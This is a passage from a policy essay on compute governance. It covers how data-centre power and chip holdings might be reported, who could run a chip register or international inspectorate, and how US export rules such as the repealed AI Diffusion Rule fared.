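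The reports would also need to use the same units. SpaceX's prospectus said the first cluster at Colossus 2 had "210 megawatts of compute power", which covered only the servers. The figure for the same cluster was 239 MW with the rest of the computing equipment, and might have been about 335 MW with cooling and other overhead. Chip counts can be ambiguous too, because one Nvidia product combines two GPUs on a single board. If SpaceX had counted boards instead of GPUs, Colossus 2 would hold twice as many GPUs as the reported number.

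A reporting rule's definition of a data centre matters as much as its units. The December 2026 law requires eligible large computing sites to pay the transmission costs assigned to them, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026). On the day Trump signed it, the Senate passed a bill to exempt sites that mainly provide internet access or other communications services. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposes the bill, warned that the exemption could cover all cloud services and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in an analysis quoted in Johnson's *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole* (2026). The group acknowledges that the bill's effect is uncertain. Although the exemption concerns costs rather than reporting, it is a good reason for a reporting rule to define data centres by their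 megawatts, which anyone can measure, because owners can describe a site's main purpose however they like.

### Neighbours who can vote

Like a mine, a data centre affects the people who live near it. They breathe exhaust from its generators, share its water supply, and may pay some of the cost of new power lines through their bills. In Oklahoma, opponents of data-centre projects worried mainly about electricity bills and how much power the projects would need, according to OK Energy Today's *Government begins survey on data center power use* (2026).

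American and European residents have more ways to act than most people who live near African oilfields. They can vote out a council, object to a permit or challenge a utility's prices before a state regulator. They can therefore act on the data they read, which readers of payment disclosures often could not do.

A council has the most power before construction starts, when it can still refuse a project or ask for better terms. An annual report on last year's electricity use comes too late to inform that decision. It would be more useful to require developers to publish forecasts of peak power, water use and generator emissions with their permit applications, followed by yearly figures that can be checked against the forecasts.

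Those later figures would also help people to check their bills. Suppose a utility spends $60 million on a power line for a 300 MW data centre and recovers the money by charging the site for each megawatt it uses. If the site uses only 100 MW, it pays $20 million and other customers are left with the remaining $40 million. Many utilities and states are writing special tariffs to prevent this, but *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) reports that the way utilities make profits is complicating the effort. Residents can't tell whether a tariff is working unless they know how much power each site asked for and how much it used.

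This audience is of limited use for AI oversight because it cares about local harm. Residents of Memphis have good reason to ask about turbines, but no particular reason to ask whether somebody in the data centre is training a dangerous model or renting chips to a barred buyer. Public energy reports would help AI oversight mostly as a by-product, by giving regulators and researchers a measured figure to compare with their own records.

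### Trade secrets and security

Operators object that site-level figures would help their rivals. Anyone who knows a site's power can estimate how many chips it has, as the Colossus 2 calculation shows, and perhaps guess at the company's costs and plans. Lawyers at DLA Piper say the confidentiality of reported data has already caused difficulties under the European rules.

But rivals can already buy much of this information. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells companies a data-centre model that relies partly on satellite images. Confidentiality therefore hides a site's size from a village council more than from a competing cloud company. The case for confidentiality is stronger for facts that outsiders can't see, such as the exact mix of chips, the customers and the price of a power contract.

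A respondent to the Commission's consultation, quoted by Landmark Chambers, raised a separate security concern about sites in secret locations that hold government data. The directive already has an exemption for defence and civil protection, but the respondent complained that it was unclear who decides whether a site qualifies. This supports letting a regulator decide case by case, but not the EU's blanket clause, which also covers large commercial sites that anyone can find on a map.

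Most of the conflict between transparency and security disappears if some data is published and the rest goes only to regulators. A site's annual electricity use, water use and emissions matter to its neighbours and are of little use to a thief. Chip identities, their positions in the building and customer names matter to regulators, but publishing them would help thieves and spies. Hourly power use is the hardest case because researchers could use it to detect training runs. Competitors could also use it to learn when a company is training its next model, a problem that annual totals avoid.

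Local secrecy often begins before there is anything to report, because developers commonly ask officials to sign non-disclosure agreements before revealing who wants to build or how much power and water the site will need. Councils have some reason to agree. If the buyer's name leaks, landowners may raise their prices, and the developer can take the project and its tax revenue to another county.

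The Dalles kept Google's water use secret long after the company had built its data centres there. When The Oregonian newspaper asked for the records, the city sued in 2021 to keep them closed, arguing that they were a trade secret. It gave up in December 2022. The records showed that Google's use had nearly tripled in five years, to more than a quarter of all the water the city consumed. Google went on building data centres there, which is some evidence that publishing the figure did the company little harm.

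A rule could keep the legitimate part of these agreements by making them expire when a developer applies for a permit. By then the developer has usually secured the land, so the price argument no longer applies, but residents still have time to object. The rule would have to cover the whole state or country, because a council that refused to sign could lose the project to a willing neighbour.

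## Who should run a compute reporting system, and what would make it last?

Countries compete for data centres, so a government that requires more reporting than its rivals may lose investment to them. Who runs a reporting system therefore affects both which countries join and how well it works. The United States issued its own worldwide system, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025 and dropped it before enforcing any of it.

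### What a chip register would record

Sastry and colleagues suggest four ways for governments to see who is developing AI: creating an international AI chip registry, making estimates from public information, requiring cloud providers and AI developers to report the computing used in training, and monitoring what chips are doing in ways that protect privacy. A registry would show who holds the hardware, while the reports from cloud providers would show who uses it.

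A more detailed proposal, which circulated on online forums about AI risk, would give the register to an international non-profit and record each chip's manufacture, sales, rentals and destruction. Buyers would have to confirm every sale, to stop sellers from claiming to have passed on chips they still held. Companies would report a sale or rental within about a week, and buyers would have to name their real owners. The register would stop following a chip once it went to a low-risk buyer, such as someone who wants it for video games.

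The same proposal suggests a deposit of perhaps 5% of a chip's price, refunded over five years to whoever owns the chip. On a $27,000 chip that is $1,350, or $270 a year. This would not deter a reseller who can earn an extra $13,000 by selling the chip to a barred buyer. It would work better as a way to detect such sales, because if nobody claimed the refunds on 500 chips from one distributor, the register's staff would know to investigate that distributor.

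*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that chipmakers report how many chips they make, their technical specifications and their sales to an international body. A linked database would use serial numbers to track each chip's later owners and the use they declared for it. Auditors would check the entries against factory logs, customs papers and cloud companies' purchase records, and would sometimes arrive unannounced.

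Most companies that carried out due diligence under the American conflict minerals rules could not say where their metal came from. This makes the rules a weaker precedent for tracing chipmaking equipment than the paper suggests when it cites their combination of paperwork, outside audits and central registries. Surprise visits and factory logs would help more than paperwork in tracing the equipment, but the minerals rules require neither.

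*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* covers ways to check declarations between governments that may try to deceive each other, such as the United States and China. Inspectors could start straight away by installing cameras to check that no declared chips leave the building. The report recommends tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres, partly because developers may learn to spread one large training run across many small sites, in which case even a site with 5,000 chips might need watching. It also recommends interviews and whistleblower programmes, which work for almost any kind of rule.

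A register could begin with factory output and sales to the largest owners, the easiest records to collect, and add resellers and rentals once someone can check them.

### Three possible operators

A national regulator, an international inspectorate and a committee on the EITI model would differ most in how they deal with cheating.

| | National regulator | International inspectorate | Multi-stakeholder body |
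|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads the data | Officials of one government | Inspectors, and member governments as far as the treaty allows | Anyone |
| Who can act on it | The same officials, through licences, fines and prosecutions | Member governments, using the inspectors' findings | Voters, journalists and lenders; the board can suspend a country |
| If a company cheats | It pays a fine or loses its supply of chips | Its own government has to punish it, or suppliers stop selling to it | It gets bad publicity, plus any penalty in national law |
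| If a government cheats | Nobody inside the system can punish it | Other members can cut off its chips, but it can leave | The board suspends it, but it can leave |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export office, is the nearest thing to a national compute regulator. It can already refuse licences and fine sellers, but foreign governments can't read its files. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (1 December 2026) reported that Malaysian minister Johari Abdul Ghani was struggling to enforce new American rules because his officials had no proper records of who bought chips in the country. American officials may know the buyers' names, but they would need Malaysia's cooperation to get into the buildings.

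A national regulator is also only as independent as its government allows. According to the BIS (2026) press release for the latest chip rule, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Officials who take instructions on the rules may also take instructions on which gaps in the data to pursue, and outsiders would not be able to tell.

An international inspectorate could give Malaysia and the United States the same information. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, the international body would keep the register and raise warnings but have no power over states. Member states would punish violations by refusing to supply chips, manufacturing equipment or design software.

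Losing access to new chips would hurt a country quickly. If the world's stock of AI computing power keeps growing about 2.5-fold a year, it will be 6.25 times larger in two years, and a country that started with 5% of it and got no new chips would hold 0.8%. By contrast, the Republic of the Congo's diamonds did not lose value during its three years outside the Kimberley Process.

The threat of cutting off chip supplies works only on countries that buy their chips abroad. Nobody could easily cut off the United States, where most chip designers are based, and China makes a growing share of its own chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that export controls make inspection easier by keeping chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to cooperate. But the controls also leave the excluded countries with less to gain from signing.

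A committee of governments, companies and campaigners would be well suited to overseeing reports on electricity and water use, because residents can act on the published figures, but it would be poorly suited to overseeing chip records. The forum proposal would make the whole register public by default, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes the locations of nuclear reactors. Unlike reactors, chips can be stolen, and a thief could resell a crate of them for millions of dollars. A public register could name the owners and give rough quantities without listing serial numbers or the rooms where the chips are kept.

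National regulators could start soonest, because some already collect the data. An international inspectorate becomes necessary when governments need to check on one another, since no regulator can credibly vouch for its own government. Adding an inspectorate later would be much easier if national regulators used the same record format from the beginning.

### Campaigners without the data

Campaigners help run the EITI because they sit on the committee and can read the figures. They couldn't have the same role in a confidential register of chips, but they could supervise the people who run it.

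Suppose a regulator has an oversight board that includes researchers and campaigners. The board learns that 50,000 chips were unaccounted for last year and 52,000 this year, that inspectors visited 12 sites, and that the regulator refused no licences, but it doesn't see customers' names. It can ask the regulator to explain these figures and publish the answer. This would deal with the main danger of a confidential system, which is that the regulator collects everything and does nothing. But the regulator supplies the figures, so it could count trivial visits to look busy.

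Vetted researchers could check the records more closely. The United States lets approved researchers use confidential census data, and the forum proposal suggests something similar for chips. A researcher would apply with a question, work on the records under supervision and take away only results that identified nobody. An independent panel would have to pick the researchers, because a regulator could choose friendly ones, as some governments have done with the groups on their EITI committees.

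Outsiders can also investigate without official access. Global Witness traced Rwandan coltan with interviews and customs data, and Epoch AI estimates the size of data centres from satellite images. Public totals would give such investigators official figures to check. If a government declared 200,000 chips and satellite images suggested enough power for 500,000, journalists could ask about the difference.

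None of this works where the government punishes people who ask questions. Azerbaijan froze the bank accounts of independent groups that took part in the EITI, and a government willing to do that over oil is unlikely to be gentler over military computing. In such countries, foreign inspectors would have to replace domestic campaigners, and a treaty would have to give the inspectors a right of entry.

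### Public totals, confidential files and site visits

The system can show different information to different readers. The public would see totals for each country and each site's annual electricity use. Regulators would see owners, sales and large rentals. Inspectors would see the chips themselves and check them against the owner's list, but would take away only the result. A host government could get the entries for chips in its territory, which is roughly what Malaysia asked for, but a corrupt official could sell those entries to smugglers.

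Even a published total can reveal how many chips a company owns. Suppose a country announces that it has 90,000 AI chips, all owned by two companies. The company with 60,000 can subtract its own chips and learn that its rival has 30,000. If there were three owners, each could learn only the combined holdings of the other two. Statistical agencies often withhold figures with very few contributors for this reason. Because five American companies hold most of the world's AI computing power, many national totals would have this problem.

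A regulator could publish regional totals or delay publication by a year. The delay would protect companies well because the stock of computing power grows fast. At 2.5-fold annual growth, last year's total is only 40% of the current one. But the delay would also make the figures less useful to anyone trying to judge how much computing power a country has now.

Governments that don't trust a central register could have operators file sealed lists instead. An operator would add a long random number to its list of chips, run the result through a standard mathematical function that produces a short code, and file only the code. Nobody could work out the list from the code, but changing a single entry would produce a different code. When inspectors arrived months later, the operator would give them the list and the random number. They would recompute the code to check that the list was the original,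 then compare the list with the chips in the racks.

A spy who stole a register of sealed lists would get only codes. But if two operators declared the same 5,000 chips, nobody would notice unless inspectors opened both lists, whereas a central register would show the duplicates at once. Sealed lists therefore make more sense between rival governments than for export control, where duplicates and gaps are the main evidence of smuggling.

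### What a country would gain by joining

Countries joined the EITI because lenders and donors wanted it and because membership improved their reputation. They joined the Kimberley Process because members traded rough diamonds only with one another. The second incentive was stronger, and access to chips is a close equivalent for compute.

American rules already reward reporting. BIS's November rule on diversion and rental, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exempts companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States from the new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries, as long as the seller reports the sales. An American cloud company in Kuala Lumpur can therefore avoid the licence requirement if the seller reports, but a Malaysian competitor can't, however much it is willing to disclose.

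Under the same rule, governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export system. This approach is closer to the Kimberley Process than to the EITI, except that one country sets the terms.

Letting any company or country earn the exemption would give them a reason to accept inspections. If a $27,000 chip earns back its price evenly over four years, a three-month wait for a licence loses a sixteenth of that, or about $1,700. On an order of 10,000 chips, the loss is $17 million, far more than the few hundred thousand dollars that companies have said disclosure rules cost them. The loss may be larger because chips earn most when they are new.

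The reward has to be predictable, though. *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the American official Jacob Helberg called Singapore the benchmark for trusted AI data centres. Shortly before, Washington had put Singapore on the list of countries with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. A government that gets praise and a licence requirement in the same month has little reason to pay for a new inspection agency. An agreement would need to state what a country must do to come off the list and how long it can expect to stay off.

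Easier licences also become a weaker incentive as other suppliers improve. A country that dislikes the conditions may turn to Huawei, whereas diamond producers had no rival market of similar size. Easier licences would offer nothing to the United States or China, so each would join only if it valued knowing about the other's chips more than it feared revealing its own.

### The January rule that fell and the one that stayed

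BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule let close allies buy computing power freely, continued to shut out China and other countries under American arms embargoes, and set national import limits for the more than 120 countries in between. Gayed (2026), whose investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* welcomes the repeal, describes the limits as rationing.

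The reporting duties were modest by comparison. Under BIS (2025), a buyer in an allied country had to sign a promise not to pass the chips to barred users or rent them out for certain kinds of training. The seller had to send that promise to BIS once, and only for buyers receiving chips that added up to 253 million points of processing performance, or roughly 15,800 H100s. Companies using a separate manufacturing exemption had a more useful duty. They had to keep their own small material balance, recording how many controlled items entered and left each facility and updating the figures at least every six months.

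Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 BIS announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) describes the confusion that followed. A year after the announcement, the Government Accountability Office found that it counted as a rule, which BIS should have sent to Congress before it could formally take effect, but the office had no power to make BIS enforce the original rule.

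The Diffusion Rule had also moved an older requirement, a licence to sell chips to Chinese-owned companies in other countries, into a new part of the regulations. Exporters asked whether that requirement had lapsed too, and BIS answered on 31 May 2026 that it still applied. BIS struck out most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, noting that it had "never been enforced". For 18 months, the regulations had included requirements that BIS had said it would not enforce, much as the conflict minerals rule has since 2017.

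Another chip rule from the same week survived. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), dated 16 January, required chip fabricators to vet new customers and report more about sales to newer customers who might divert chips. In April 2026 BIS (2026) extended one of the rule's deadlines for chip designers to the end of the year, and in November it tightened the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS also kept the Diffusion Rule's manufacturing exemption, which came with facility records.

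The surviving duties may have lasted because they fall on a small number of manufacturers who already keep such records, and because they don't limit how many chips friendly countries can buy. The Diffusion Rule tied its reports to quotas, so opposition to the quotas ended the reports too. Two cases aren't enough to prove this, but the payment rule for oil companies had a similar history. Opponents attacked the details of disclosure, and the basic duty survived.

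By December 2026 several narrower duties had taken the place of the worldwide rule.

| Who reports | What BIS learns |
|---|---|
| Sellers to American-owned companies in the five listed countries, every month from 1 December 2026 | Sales that no longer need a licence |
| Companies applying to sell approved chips to China | The chips' remote users in China, Russia and six other places |
| Chip fabricators | Sales to newer customers who might divert chips |

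The duty to list remote users comes from BIS's January 2026 rule on sales to China. The monthly date comes from Gayed.

These reports record sales and planned users, but they don't require owners to show a year later that the chips are still there. BIS could therefore add up the monthly reports to find how many chips were sold, but it would need a location rule such as the Chip Security Act to count the chips still in place.

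The newer duties could also change. The November rule took effect at once, but the public can comment until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about earlier data-centre deals contestable. BIS told companies in 2009 and 2014 that export rules did not cover renting out computing power, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Companies that relied on this advice may argue in court that BIS can't narrow it so sharply without a new law. A court rejected the first payment rule because the SEC had misread its statute.

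A statute would make a reporting system harder to drop. The payment disclosure requirement survived two defeats because it was written into Section 1504, whereas a press release was enough to stop the Diffusion Rule. Similar requirements in other countries would also help, as they did for the payment rule.

### Small firms and state power

Critics fear that reporting will favour large companies because its fixed costs weigh more heavily on small ones. If a chip report cost $300,000, as the British tax authority estimated for payment reports, a company with 750 H100s worth $20 million would spend 1.5% of its hardware's value on reporting. The owner of 440,000 chips at the same price would spend about 0.0025%. At the $830 that American officials expect a short data-centre survey to cost, the expense would be negligible for both. Whether reporting puts small companies at a disadvantage therefore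 depends mostly on how the form is designed.

Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving out small-scale computing. To stop companies from splitting their holdings to stay under a threshold, the November rule from BIS already counts data centres as one when operators have linked them to work together.

Exemptions can entrench large companies more than paperwork does. Gayed says the American exemption in the five countries is good for Nvidia investors because it favours US companies over foreign competitors. A foreign competitor would reasonably see the same exemption as protection for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Opening it to any company that reports and accepts inspection would remove most of this advantage without weakening the checks.

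The fear of surveillance is harder to answer. A list of chip owners reveals little about anyone's private life, but customer checks reveal more. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would have large cloud customers document the AI projects they intend to run, and suggests that governments could cut off cloud services, internet connections or even electricity for owners who break the rules. A government could use that power against a newspaper that criticized it or a company that backed the opposition. Even the forum proposal, which would stop tracking low-risk buyers, would keep a shop's order number so that investigators could find the buyer later.

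Supporters can reply that governments already license the chips and can prosecute their owners, and that a register limited to large clusters would not cover ordinary people. Sastry and colleagues recommend reserving such controls for risks serious enough to justify acting in advance, reviewing the controls periodically and adding legal safeguards. A law could bar officials from using the register for any other purpose, and courts could hear appeals before anyone lost access to chips.

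These safeguards depend on the same governments that would hold the data. Countries with independent courts can enforce them, but others probably can't, even under the same treaty. An international register would therefore do less harm if it recorded how many chips each owner has and where they are, and left customers' identities and projects with national regulators that answer to their own courts.
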